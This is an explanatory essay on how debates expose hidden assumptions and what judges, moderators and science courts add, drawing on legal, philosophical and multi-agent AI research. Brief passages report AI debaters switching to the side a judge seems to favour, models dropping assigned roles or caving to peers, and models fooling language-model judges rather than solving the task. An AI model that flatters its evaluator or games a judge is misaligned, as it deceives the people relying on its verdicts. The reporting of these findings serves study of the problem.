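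Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't hope to change a role-player's mind. This may matter less in a judged debate, where debaters are trying to change the judge's mind and must answer challenges whether or not they believe their own side. Nemeth's accomplices followed a script, so they could not answer questions about their premises. The experiments also measured how many thoughts and solutions people produced, and people can produce many of both without noticing an unstated premise. The results are a reason to worry about assigned stances, but the experiments did not test those stances under the rules of a judged debate.

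Playing devil's advocate is also hard on the person who does it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people in this role struggled to argue points they did not believe, so their objections were superficial, and their colleagues came to dislike them. The paper proposes giving the role to AI agents instead.

### Two models and a missing premise

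Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, tested directly whether debate helps identify a hidden assumption. Each item in their test consists of a claim, a reason and two candidate premises, only one of which correctly links the reason to the claim. For example, one item pairs the claim "Young people's votes matter" and the reason "All votes matter" with the candidates "Many young people vote" and "Many young people don't vote". The 444 items come from a public collection of arguments from online debates, and guessing would get half right.

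GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, first answered the items alone. Two copies then debated each item for up to ten rounds. In some runs each copy chose which premise to defend, and in others the researchers assigned one premise to each. The copies either took turns or wrote simultaneously.

| Set-up | Items correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 352 | 79.3% |
| Chosen stances, taking turns | 386 | 86.9% |
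| Chosen stances, simultaneous | 375 | 84.5% |
| Assigned stances, taking turns | 310 | 69.8% |
| Assigned stances, simultaneous | 320 | 72.1% |

Speaking order made no statistically significant difference, but how the copies got their stances did. When they took turns with chosen stances, they correctly answered 49 items that the single model had got wrong and missed 15 that it had got right. With assigned stances, the counts were 35 and 77.

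No judge took part. An item counted as correct only if both copies settled on the right premise, and a debate without agreement after ten rounds counted as an error. This rule puts assigned stances at a disadvantage because the copies always start out disagreeing, while copies that happen to choose the same premise can stop at once. Ku and colleagues give a single accuracy figure that doesn't separate deadlocks from wrong agreements, so some of the errors may be debates in which one copy defended the right premise to the end and a judge could have ruled in its favour.

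Other failures would have been harder to correct. In one transcript, a copy with the weaker premise persuaded its opponent to accept that premise. Ku and colleagues noticed that copies with assigned stances often opened with emphatic phrases such as "It must be true that", and they think this show of certainty can mislead the opponent. It might also mislead a judge.

The gain from chosen stances must come mainly from items on which the copies first disagreed, since they had nothing to debate on the others. Ku and colleagues credit the exchange of reasons, and found that more rounds did not help. They did not compare debate with a vote among several independent answers, which would have shown how much of the gain came from asking the model more than once. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by contrast, debate always lowered the accuracy of groups of models on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday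 knowledge. The models read one another's solutions, updated their answers and then voted.

### Finding a premise to attack

Ku and colleagues gave their debaters two premises to choose from, but a real opponent has to think of the premise first. In *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) studied this harder task on 100 debate topics. One example is the argument that schools should abolish homework because it takes away students' free time. This argument assumes that free time is important for students' development. Working with experienced debaters, they defined a *critical* premise as one that supports a key part of an argument and that the person making the argument has not explained very well.

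The most thorough method tested had a model list every stated and unstated premise, choose the most critical one and attack it. The baseline simply asked for a short counter-argument. When the model did the thorough method's steps one at a time, GPT-4o, acting as evaluator, placed its arguments among the strongest 73% of the time, against 76% for the baseline. The baseline also did better at attacking implicit premises. When a single prompt contained all the steps, the thorough method did better, by 65% to 53%. So models often attack unstated premises without being told to look for them, and a separate search can make the argument worse if it commits them to a poor target.

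Choosing which premise to attack was the difficult part. In an earlier study by the same group, experts agreed with 79% of GPT-4's choices but only 51% of Claude 2.1's, and they sometimes disagreed with one another. An opponent who wants to attack the weakest premise may therefore pick the wrong one. Current models are much stronger than these, but they still have to guess which premises a judge will find weak.

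### What AI debaters choose to defend

Ku and colleagues' results seem to favour letting debaters choose their own stances, but a debater who knows something about the judge may not choose sincerely. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. Then they let the models choose a side to defend before a judge whose description suggested the opposite view. The models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

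The judge in the debates was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their stated beliefs. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it generally rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also engaged with the opponent more and attacked more. A debater arguing against its beliefs might therefore be good at exposing the other side's assumptions and still lose the debate.

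The judge's own views probably limited the effect of sincerity. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues also warn that their method of measuring a model's beliefs is fairly weak.

Some models don't keep to an assigned stance, so anyone who relies on an AI opponent should first check that it does oppose. *When Roles Fail* (2026) had models analyse political statements as charitable or critical advocates. A single contradicting fact could make a charitable advocate give up its role, while critical advocates were better at keeping theirs. Mistral Large tended to drop the role, and Claude Sonnet tended to argue the opposite side. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six AI agents debated and voted on constitutional provisions, one of them with an adversarial persona called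 the Hegemon. The Hegemon voted against 0% to 94% of the provisions, depending on the model.

Value judgments raise a further problem because a debater can mention a value without relying on it. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 human debates from Chinese competitions with AI-generated debates on the same topics. It classified the arguments using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. On average, the human debates appealed to 4.9 of the ten values, and the AI debates to between 5.4 and 5.6.

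Individual turns in the AI debates also appealed to a wider range of values than those in the human debates. On the motion "Love is a necessity for humanity", the human speakers concentrated on care for others and the welfare of humanity, while an AI system appealed to care, pleasure, conformity, achievement, security, autonomy and stimulation. Li and colleagues asked 120 judges from university debating teams to rate debates without knowing their source. The judges rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.0 against 5.8 out of 7). But when they compared a human debate with an AI debate, they chose the human one as more focused 74% of the time.

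An opponent has more to question when a speaker mentions more values. But a speaker who mentions seven in one turn may never say how much each one matters, and disputes like Marta and Tom's depend on that. Li and colleagues measured which values appeared in the text, so their results don't show whether the opponent challenged any of them.

### Premises that both debaters hold

An opponent has no reason to challenge a premise that both debaters believe, and may not notice it. Suppose banning cars from a city centre would push traffic into the suburbs and cause accidents there, but both debaters count only deaths in the centre. They could question each other's figures at length without mentioning the suburbs.

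The chance that Marta and Tom both miss an assumption is the chance that Marta misses it, multiplied by the chance that Tom misses it *given that Marta has*. Say each of them misses 30% of assumptions. If their oversights are unrelated, they will both miss only 9%. If Tom misses 90% of the assumptions that Marta misses, they will both miss 27%, and he has hardly helped. Tom misses 30% overall in either case, so the difference comes from how much his oversights overlap with hers.

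The overlap is likely to be large when the debaters are copies of one model, as they were in Ku and colleagues' experiment. Copies have the same training and differ only through chance or their instructions. Using two different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time on one set of questions. These are extreme pairs, but more accurate models generally had more errors in common, so a more capable opponent could have more of the same blind spots. The study used test questions and job applications, so it is only indirect evidence of how often models would overlook the same premise.

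Sometimes a debater has the missing premise but stops defending it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers repeated an answer that conflicted with a model's own. Some models gave in, yet measurements of their internal activity showed that they still represented the premise behind their original answer, though this does not prove that they still believed it. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. A statement may look like an axiom because one side has stopped objecting, and a visible record of each debater's commitments makes that less likely.

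Telling a debater to disagree does little to change either side's position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. Over a full debate, the models kept their first choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Positions rarely changed even when one model had private instructions to oppose another. Combining models from different companies changed what they wrote, but they switched positions in only about 5% of turns. The paper recommends giving debaters different information, environments or tools, though it leaves testing this to future work. In the car debate, that could mean giving Tom the accident figures for the suburbs.

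## Why a third party is needed, and what judges and moderators do

If Tom brings up accidents in the suburbs, Marta can reply that the debate is about the city centre. Tom will answer that a ban hasn't prevented a death if it has only moved it a few kilometres. Both have a stake in whether the suburbs count and neither has the authority to decide, so they could spend the rest of the debate arguing about its scope.

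Debaters also have little reason to end the debate. Conceding a point gives the opponent something to use, so each will hold out even on points that look lost. A debater who is losing can always prolong the debate by asking another "Why?" A neutral third party can rule on what is relevant, count a refusal to answer against the debater who refuses, and end the exchange.

### What each third party may do

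Besides judges and moderators, a debate may have a *mediator*, who helps the two sides find something both can accept, or an *audience*, which listens and in some formats votes. They differ mainly in their powers:

| | Enforces the rules | Proposes terms both sides might accept | Decides who made the better case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Often | No | Yes |
| Moderator | Yes | No | No |
| Mediator | Usually | Yes | No |
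| Audience | No | No | Only if it has a vote |

One person can hold more than one of these roles. While the lawyers argue, a trial judge mostly keeps order and rules on which evidence to admit and which side has to prove what. In a trial without a jury, the same judge then decides the case.

With a judge or an audience present, Marta doesn't need Tom to admit anything. A former college debater recalls in The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* that debaters never expected the other team to give up mid-round, because they were trying to convince the judge. In *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), the audience that an argument must satisfy can be either the opponent or a neutral third party. If it is the opponent, Marta has to satisfy Tom, who loses if she succeeds.

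Mediators have a different aim, which is to get the two sides to agree, and this can be a reason to leave a hidden assumption alone. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses a language-model system, presented by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in 2024, that helps people with diverse views find common ground. Marta and Tom would probably both sign "the city should protect pedestrians at reasonable cost", since "reasonable" could mean 5 million euros per life to her and 2 million to him. Signing it might help them work together, but it would not help a judge choose between them.

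### From the wording to the verdict

The third party's work starts before the debate, with the wording of the claim. "The city should ban cars from its centre" leaves open whether the ban covers taxis, delivery vans and disabled residents. Unless someone settles this, one debater may defend a ban with exemptions while the other attacks a ban without any.

Someone also has to decide who carries the *burden of proof*, the duty to give reasons. *The Normative Structure Of Adjudicative Dialogue* (1998) distinguishes a *bare* challenge, such as "How do you know?", from one that comes with a reason for doubt. Bare challenges take no effort, and a debater could repeat them forever, so the paper allows them only against claims that are not already reasonably likely, given what both sides know. For example, someone asked "How do you know that you have ancestors?" may fairly ask what the reason for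 doubt is.

Applying this rule can bring out hidden assumptions. Suppose Marta assumes that a ban would reduce deaths across the whole city, and Tom asks how she knows. She replies that it is obviously likely. Tom says that a similar ban elsewhere pushed traffic into the suburbs. Her claim is now less likely given what they both know, so she has to defend it. Marta has learned about the suburbs through an argument that was only about who had to give reasons.

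The paper leaves the two sides to apply the rule themselves and acknowledges that pride, ego or closed-mindedness may stop them from resolving their dispute. A moderator with nothing at stake can apply the rule more easily, though "reasonably likely" still leaves a lot to the moderator's judgment.

In *Better debates* (2023), the blogger TsviBT lists many smaller jobs for facilitators and other helpers. Facilitators would point out when the debaters use a word in different senses, when one relies on a background assumption the other doesn't share, or when one keeps evading a question. They would also return to threads that both debaters have forgotten and ask for quiet when someone needs time to think. Other helpers would check simple facts and map the argument on a screen. TsviBT calls the list armchair speculation. It doesn't include a judge, because TsviBT wants debates without fixed sides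 or a vote.

A moderator can expose an evasion, but only a judge can penalize the debater for it, by counting it in the verdict. The judge also helps decide where the questions stop, because an axiom needs the judge's acceptance too. This gives a debate some protection against premises that both debaters share. If Marta and Tom have both forgotten the suburbs, the judge can still ask about them, unless the judge has forgotten them too.

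### Dropping the contest

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on legal procedure and found that participants wanted a third party to have more control when time was short, when a standard for deciding existed, and when they were competing with each other. In a 1977 review of the book that collected the experiments, Diamond and Zeisel object that the rules prohibited compromise. The vast majority of real lawsuits settle before trial, many without even informal help from a judge. But two people can split the money without agreeing on who was right, so a settlement may leave their assumptions unchanged.

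*Double crux* is a more ambitious alternative. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. If giving up one belief would change your mind about another, the first is a *crux* for the second. In double crux, two people look for a crux they share instead of trying to win. In CFAR's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms might find that their disagreement depends on whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. They still disagree, but about something narrower that they can investigate.

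Marta and Tom also have a double crux, which is whether preventing a death is worth at least 3.33 million euros. Marta would stop supporting the ban if she decided it wasn't, and Tom would support the ban if he decided it was. They could have found this crux without a judge, as long as both were willing to answer questions.

Critics of double crux think such cases are rare. On most difficult questions, a thoughtful person's view rests on many considerations, and losing any one lowers their confidence only a little. The two people may also have different cruxes, so a fact that would convince one might not convince the other. CFAR's own instructions mention people who have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough.

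The evidence here about double crux is all anecdotal. A CFAR instructor said that single cruxes are more common than one might think, particularly when people with similar goals disagree about what to do. The instructor had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* observes that the technique had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, perhaps because it is hard to learn without a teacher and many examples.

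Still, double crux is a fair test of the case for a third party. When neither person is trying to win, they have little to lose by conceding and nothing to gain by stalling. But two people who mean well can still talk past each other, so CFAR does suggest a three-person version. Whoever is saying least tries to work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and offers a translation. That person then joins in, and someone else takes over. A judge therefore seems necessary mainly when debaters want to win, while a moderator can help even when they don't. Without a contest, though, people also lose the rivalry that made each of them search for the other's weakest premise.

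Scientists have their own version, *adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers with opposing views design a study together. In 1988 Miriam Erez and Gary Latham, whose findings conflicted on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals, designed four experiments with Edwin Locke as the neutral third party. The experiments showed that much of the conflict came from how each had treated the comparison group, whose members had no say in their goals. Latham had given them reasons for the goals, while Erez had only told them what to do. Both researchers called such goals "assigned", so the difference was easy to miss.

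Locke didn't have to pick a winner, because Erez and Latham had agreed on what to test. Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell argue that adversarial collaboration is easiest where it is least needed, among camps that respect each other and accept the same tests. In bitterly divided fields, each side treats a concession as weakness. A neutral arbiter can't do much in those fields. A judge can still give a verdict, but the losing side may not believe it.

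### Who controls the evidence

Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that Thibaut and Walker distinguished *decision control*, the power to determine the outcome, from *process control*, the power to gather and select the information used to decide it. In their *inquisitorial* procedure, the court has both. In an *adversarial* procedure, the court decides the outcome, but the two sides investigate and choose what to present. A judged debate is adversarial in this sense, though the judge takes back a little process control with each question.

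They thought the choice between inquisitorial and adversarial procedures should depend on the dispute. They favored an inquisitorial body for questions of scientific fact, where everyone gains from the right answer, and adversarial hearings for conflicts over who gets what, where people care most about fair treatment. For the rare disputes that involve both, they proposed separate stages for truth and justice, an idea close to the "science court" that Americans were then debating.

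Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the common belief that opposing lawyers bring more facts to light. They gave 104 first-year law students the case of a man who stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him to the floor of a tavern. The question was whether this was self-defence. The students played lawyers and bought facts from the experimenter, each fact costing more than the one before. Partisan lawyers were told that their pay depended partly on winning for a client, and court-minded lawyers were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Both groups then chose which facts to pass on.

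Partisans searched harder only when most of what they found was bad for their client. They passed on almost none of the damaging facts, while the court-minded lawyers passed on a fair sample. The table shows how much of the evidence that reached the judge favoured a given side:

| Share of the facts found that favoured the side | Both lawyers partisan | Both lawyers court-minded | Only that side's lawyer partisan |
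|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 36% | About 25% | About 33% |
| 50% | About 50% | About 50% | 60% |
| 75% | About 64% | About 75% | 88% |

Two partisans therefore made a lopsided case look closer than it was. This helps if the lawyers happened to find an unrepresentative set of facts, but it misleads the judge if the evidence really is lopsided. The judge also did not learn more from partisans. Pairs of partisans presented 18 or 19 different facts on average and court-minded pairs presented about 20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

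Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) found a related bias in a mathematical model in which each side offers the court an interpretation of the evidence. An extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains its side more if it does. When the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation is more likely to be right, its decisions favour the side with the less likely, more extreme one. Marta and Tom would have a similar reason to exaggerate if the city planned to adopt the winner's figure for the value of preventing a death.

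The law students sat in separate cubicles and never questioned each other, so the experiment did not include the part of a debate that exposes hidden assumptions. But partisans withheld slightly less information when they believed their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students had misread some damaging facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that the students expected the opponent to reveal the facts anyway, just as defence lawyers often ask their own clients about past convictions before the prosecutor can. If so, the prospect of a challenge can make a debater more open.

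Another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments supported the adversarial form. Half the participants first read about other cases in which the act in question was usually unlawful. Everyone then heard 25 facts for each side, either all from one presenter or from two opposed presenters. The earlier cases influenced verdicts more when there was only one presenter. Diamond and Zeisel think people may discount what partisans tell them and listen less critically to someone who appears balanced.

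Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred the adversarial procedure, but Sevier cites a later study in which Dutch participants thought the inquisitorial one was fairer. Sevier's own experiments found that people associate adversarial procedures with fair treatment and inquisitorial ones with accuracy, and are more willing to accept a decision when the procedure suits the dispute. These studies measured which procedures people trust, and those may not be the ones that reach the right answer.

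Diamond and Zeisel complain mainly that the experiments sometimes used a parody of inquisitorial procedure. In real European courts, lawyers oppose each other and suggest most of the evidence. The judge asks most of the questions, and then the lawyers may ask more. Diamond and Zeisel suspect the best procedure lies somewhere between the adversarial and inquisitorial extremes. In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, participants found an active judge no less fair than a passive one, so a judge who asks Marta about the suburbs need not seem unfair to her.

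### Instructions for the judge

A judge also needs to know what counts as winning. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems, one instruction they suggested was that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Under that instruction, Marta could win by reporting that the ban would prevent 12 deaths, without defending the link between that fact and her claim. A judge who rewards the best refutation might prefer Tom's question about a ban costing 40 billion euros, even though it doesn't show that the actual ban is a bad idea. Debaters who know which instruction a judge is following will prepare their speeches to suit it.

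Judges could vote for the answer they find more likely after hearing both sides. This is honest, but it may not punish a false statement. If Tom catches Marta making one, the judge may reasonably decide that it hardly mattered and still vote for the ban. Judges could instead treat every unanswered point as established, but this gives a large advantage to whoever speaks last.

A rule that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses discourages explanation, though it sounds stricter. Suppose Marta and Tom argue about the sum of 12, 9, 15 and 14 before a judge who has time for only two additions. Marta says it is 50 and Tom says it is 52. Marta explains that the first two numbers add up to 21 and the last two to 29. The judge adds 21 and 29, gets 50, and has one addition left.

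If Tom has to say which of Marta's two figures is wrong, the judge can check that figure and Marta will win. But if the only rule is that nobody may be caught in a falsehood, Tom can keep repeating that the total is 52. The judge can check only one of Marta's figures and has to take the other on trust. Marta's explanation gives the judge more chances to catch her in a mistake than to catch Tom, who has given no smaller figure to check.

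In Christiano's solution, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended, in the time remaining, any statement the opponent left unchallenged. When the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they spend the rest of the debate on it, and the judge decides the debate on that claim alone. Tom then loses unless he disputes the 21 or the 29. OpenAI used a similar rule in its 2019 debate experiments.

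This rule suits a search for hidden assumptions because it forces debaters to accept or dispute each reason they hear. But it also treats silence as agreement, so a premise that neither debater has noticed passes as though Tom had examined it and found nothing wrong. Christiano also considers it an open question how much a judge should infer from the fact that a claim could survive a debate of a given length.

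Judges can also pick up clues from the format. If one debater chooses an answer first and the other has to oppose it, the first will usually choose the right one, and a judge who knows this may believe whatever the first debater says. Assigning the stances at random removes that clue.

### A language model as judge

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using language models to judge debates about policy. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, Hanson argues that conventional wisdom about a policy often conflicts with details that experts know, but that when experts point this out, people accuse them of political bias. Language models usually repeat the conventional wisdom too. They can state most of the details, but don't identify the conflict until someone shows it to them.

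In Hanson's draft, two debaters agree on a claim and on a model to judge it. Each of the three writes a starting position of under 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then has about a day to write an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources. The model responds with its own analysis and a new position. There are three rounds, and the model's final position is the verdict. Hanson thinks three rounds will be enough to make the model address the conflicts between its first opinion and the expert knowledge the debaters point out.

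Having the judge restate its position after every round also helps to expose the judge's assumptions. If the model's score for the car ban rose after Marta presented the traffic study but did not move when Tom raised the cost, Tom could ask what assumption about the worth of a life lay behind the scores. But the same feedback would also help a debater who only wanted to learn which phrases raise the score.

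Hanson suggests that the participants might also agree on a framework beforehand, such as economic efficiency, and train the model to apply it, so that they would not have to argue about the framework in every debate. For Marta and Tom, this could turn the worth of a prevented death into a question about what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. The answer would still depend on a value judgment, but one that both had openly accepted as an axiom. Someone who thinks pedestrians have a right to safe streets should refuse those terms, since agreeing to them would concede the main argument before the debate began.

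Hanson expects that, at least for now, people will be less likely to accuse a language model of political bias than to accuse a human expert of it. Several readers disagreed. Critics from every political side already accuse these models of bias, and a model may inherit bias from its training text and the filters its maker adds. Outsiders can't trace how it reached a verdict, so the losing side can always blame the model.

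Other readers worried about manipulation. One feared that the debates would become a contest to find magic phrases that sway the model, and another predicted that the model would agree with whoever spoke last. Hanson's debaters write to a shared deadline, so neither can reply last, but the model still has to read one of the texts last.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some support to the worry about manipulation. It reports that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task correctly, and that training two models to argue against each other reduced the problem. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell when the judge had been fooled. A debate over a car ban has no known answer, but Hanson's debaters could at least rerun it with the texts in the opposite order, or with models from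 several companies as judges, and see whether the verdict changed.

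## What a debate can settle when the debaters hold different values

By the end of their debate about the car ban, Marta and Tom disagree only about whether preventing a death is worth 3.33 million euros. Philosophers disagree about whether further argument can help two people in this position.

### Disagreements too deep to argue about

Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, held that argument can't settle some disagreements. He began with two people arguing about errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue this way because both know the local roads and prefer their fish fresh, though neither says so. Fogelin calls an argument *normal* when people share beliefs and preferences like these, as well as ways of resolving disagreements. For example, two baseball fans who disagree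 about how many triples a player hit can look in the record book.

A *deep disagreement* is a dispute in which the parties lack the shared starting points that argument needs. It can persist even when both sides are calm, unbiased, consistent and rigorous. One of Fogelin's examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents call quotas unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters answer that the prejudice was against a group, so that group has a claim against the group that held power. The opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while the supporters assume that groups can have them too. The two sides could agree on the history and statistics and still disagree about quotas, and Fogelin admitted that he saw no way to decide between them.

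He thought that such disputes never end, and that people in a deep disagreement are no longer really arguing, because giving someone a reason means appealing to something they already accept. They can only try to convert each other.

If Fogelin is right, bringing out hidden assumptions may not help. He considered that remedy and replied that a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs, examples and ways of acting lies behind a belief like "the fetus is a person". Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but suggests that they can depend on a single proposition.

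Marta and Tom's disagreement is like that. They agree on almost everything except one number, and they argued productively for a long time before they got stuck. So people can have enough in common to argue productively but still be unable to settle their disagreement. A dispute between Tom and someone who thinks pedestrians have an absolute right to safe streets would be closer to Fogelin's examples.

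In *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, Phillips (2008) rejects Fogelin's thesis, arguing that people can pick out one belief from even a tangled system and discuss it, then discuss the beliefs that support it, though this may be slow and unsettling. Phillips also objects that Fogelin and his supporters took very easy arguments, such as those about groceries, as their model of success, so arguments about abortion were bound to look hopeless in comparison.

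Phillips thinks the common ground people need is mostly procedural. Besides some shared vocabulary, they must be willing to examine any belief the other challenges, respond rationally to evidence, let each other speak, and be sincere. They must also be able to find the point they disagree on. In one of Phillips's examples, James says that God does not exist, meaning a creator of the universe, while Aretha says that God does exist, meaning a spirit that unifies it. Both believe in the spirit and neither believes in a creator, so they could argue forever without discovering that they agree.

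A judged debate enforces some of these procedures, since debaters have to answer challenges and the judge can penalise evasion. Assigned stances don't necessarily violate the sincerity requirement, because Phillips allows people to argue from premises they don't hold as long as they make this clear. But only the judge can change sides in response to good evidence, because debaters have to keep defending their assigned stances.

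I think Phillips shows that people in a deep disagreement can keep arguing, but not that they will end up agreeing. Phillips borrows an example from Christian Campolo, a supporter of Fogelin, in which a pack of wild dogs gets onto a building site, and imagines the contractors disagreeing about what to do. One wants someone to shoot the dogs because human safety comes first. Another wants to wait for animal control because human and animal lives are of equal worth. Phillips says evidence can support or refute all the beliefs behind these positions. Evidence could show how dangerous the dogs are, but it is hard to see what evidence would show that a dog's life is worth as much as a person's.

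Phillips accepts that the procedures are hardest to follow when people have the least in common, and compares changing a belief to loosening a tooth, which may take weeks to come out. But two doctors with opposed views on medical ethics may have only minutes to decide about a patient.

According to Turner and Campolo (2005), Richard Feldman suggested that even suspending judgment can, in a way, resolve a deep disagreement. This could work for philosophers, and perhaps for a judge, but a city that suspends judgment about a car ban still allows cars in its centre.

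### Four kinds of verdict

The city has to choose even if Marta and Tom never agree, and how much their debate helps depends partly on what it asks the judge to produce. There are at least four possibilities:

| Output | What it claims | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| A winner | Marta made the better case, or Tom did | Whether to act on the result |
| A verdict on the facts | The ban would prevent so many deaths at such a cost | What a prevented death is worth, and whether to ban cars |
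| A conditional verdict | If preventing a death is worth at least 3.33 million euros, the city should ban cars; otherwise it should not | Whether it is worth that much |
| A report of the difference | The debaters agree on these points and disagree on that one | Whether either of them is right |

Naming a winner is simple and gives both debaters a reason to try hard, but it can conceal the judge's own values. If judges vote for the answer they find more convincing, one who values a prevented death at 3 million euros will side with Tom and one who values it at 4 million will side with Marta, even if they understood the debate in exactly the same way. The city would not learn from the verdict that it depended on the judge's valuation.

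If the judge can keep values out of a verdict on the facts, the verdict is useful to people with any values, but it doesn't settle what they should do.

Readers can use a conditional verdict to work out which side to support once they have decided what they value. Such a verdict works best when the disagreement comes down to one number that the judge can calculate. If the traffic study had narrowed the deaths prevented only to between 8 and 16 a year, the break-even value of preventing one death would be between 2.5 and 5 million euros, and the verdict would be vaguer. The verdict also gets longer with every value judgment in dispute. Three yes-or-no questions of value have eight possible combinations of answers, and each combination may need its own verdict.

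The most modest outcome is a report of how the debaters' values differ, which a moderator could write. The report can still be wrong, for instance if the debaters' stated disagreement is not their real one. If it is the only output, neither debater can win, so they have less reason to look for each other's hidden assumptions. A judge could avoid this by naming a winner as well as publishing the report.

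### The science court

The best-known attempt to get a verdict on the facts alone was the American *science court*. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to a 1967 article by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz about "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral or political choices. Governments usually asked committees of scientists for advice, but Kantrowitz objected that the members often had their minds made up and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to his proposal, and a group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

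The sociologist Allan Mazur had proposed something similar in 1973. As he recalls in *The Science Court* (1993), the judges would be competent scientists, though not necessarily specialists in the subject. They could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but not how many cancers to accept in return for electricity, because scientists have no special wisdom about that.

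In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz. In the task force's version of the science court, the advocates would first list the relevant facts they agreed on, then argue about the others. The court's opinion would contain the uncontested statements, its findings on the contested ones, and the questions it had no basis to answer. Kantrowitz explained in *Science Court Experiment* (1977) that the court would make no policy decisions or recommendations.

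About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, ended up endorsing a trial of it. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter then became president, and his administration had other priorities.

The science court came closest to a full test in Minnesota, where the governor proposed one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator spent months negotiating with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed to hold it. Critics took this as proof that the idea had failed. Kantrowitz answered that nobody had tried it, and that elsewhere the mere threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50.

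Mazur and Kantrowitz ran smaller trials. In New York State, scientists who disagreed about the health effects of power lines had testified at the same hearings for three years without discussing their differences directly. Mazur asked the two scientists who warned of a hazard for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists revised the list, and their opponents found it much improved. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual questions could be isolated. Kantrowitz ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the leaked chemicals at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system.

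Mazur concluded that experts disagreed about far fewer facts than they had thought. None of the few remaining disputes could be resolved yet, usually for lack of data. Judges could only have said that these disputes were unresolved, so Mazur decided that a science court didn't need judges. A referee, acting as a moderator, could help the two sides list the facts they agreed on and the facts they disputed. The court would then report where the two sides differed instead of ruling on the facts.

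Supporters of the idea ran these informal trials, mostly in universities. The trials are better evidence that experts can write such lists than that governments would use them. Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be coaxed. A government that wants a debate of this kind may have to require both sides to take part.

### Why nobody adopted it

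The change of president was only part of the reason. Kantrowitz blamed politicians and scientists in Washington for praising new procedures while refusing to create an institution they might not be able to control. Jurs collects the objections of critics. Some feared that a "supreme court" of science would silence dissenters and make it harder for them to get funded. Others said that anyone who understood a technical dispute well enough to judge it would already have taken a side, or that adversarial hearings were a bad way to find the truth. A scientist who later took part in a science court on global warming, organised to inform the World Bank, came away discouraged and complained of the court's litigious atmosphere in The Scientist's *Science Court*.

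The most important objection here is that judges can't separate facts from values. Barry Casper argued that even choosing which questions are significant usually involves value judgments. A court that ruled on deaths in the city centre, for example, would already have decided to leave out the suburbs. In the 1990s a US government report on regulation dismissed the science court, largely because of doubts that anyone could separate scientific issues from policy.

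Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that you "can better separate facts and values if you try". He accepted that deciding to try is itself a value judgment, and suspected that Vice President Al Gore, who had issued the report, did not want to separate them. Kantrowitz's essay also suggests how difficult the separation is, because he discusses global warming by attacking the motives of people who warned about it and does not address the evidence that the planet is warming.

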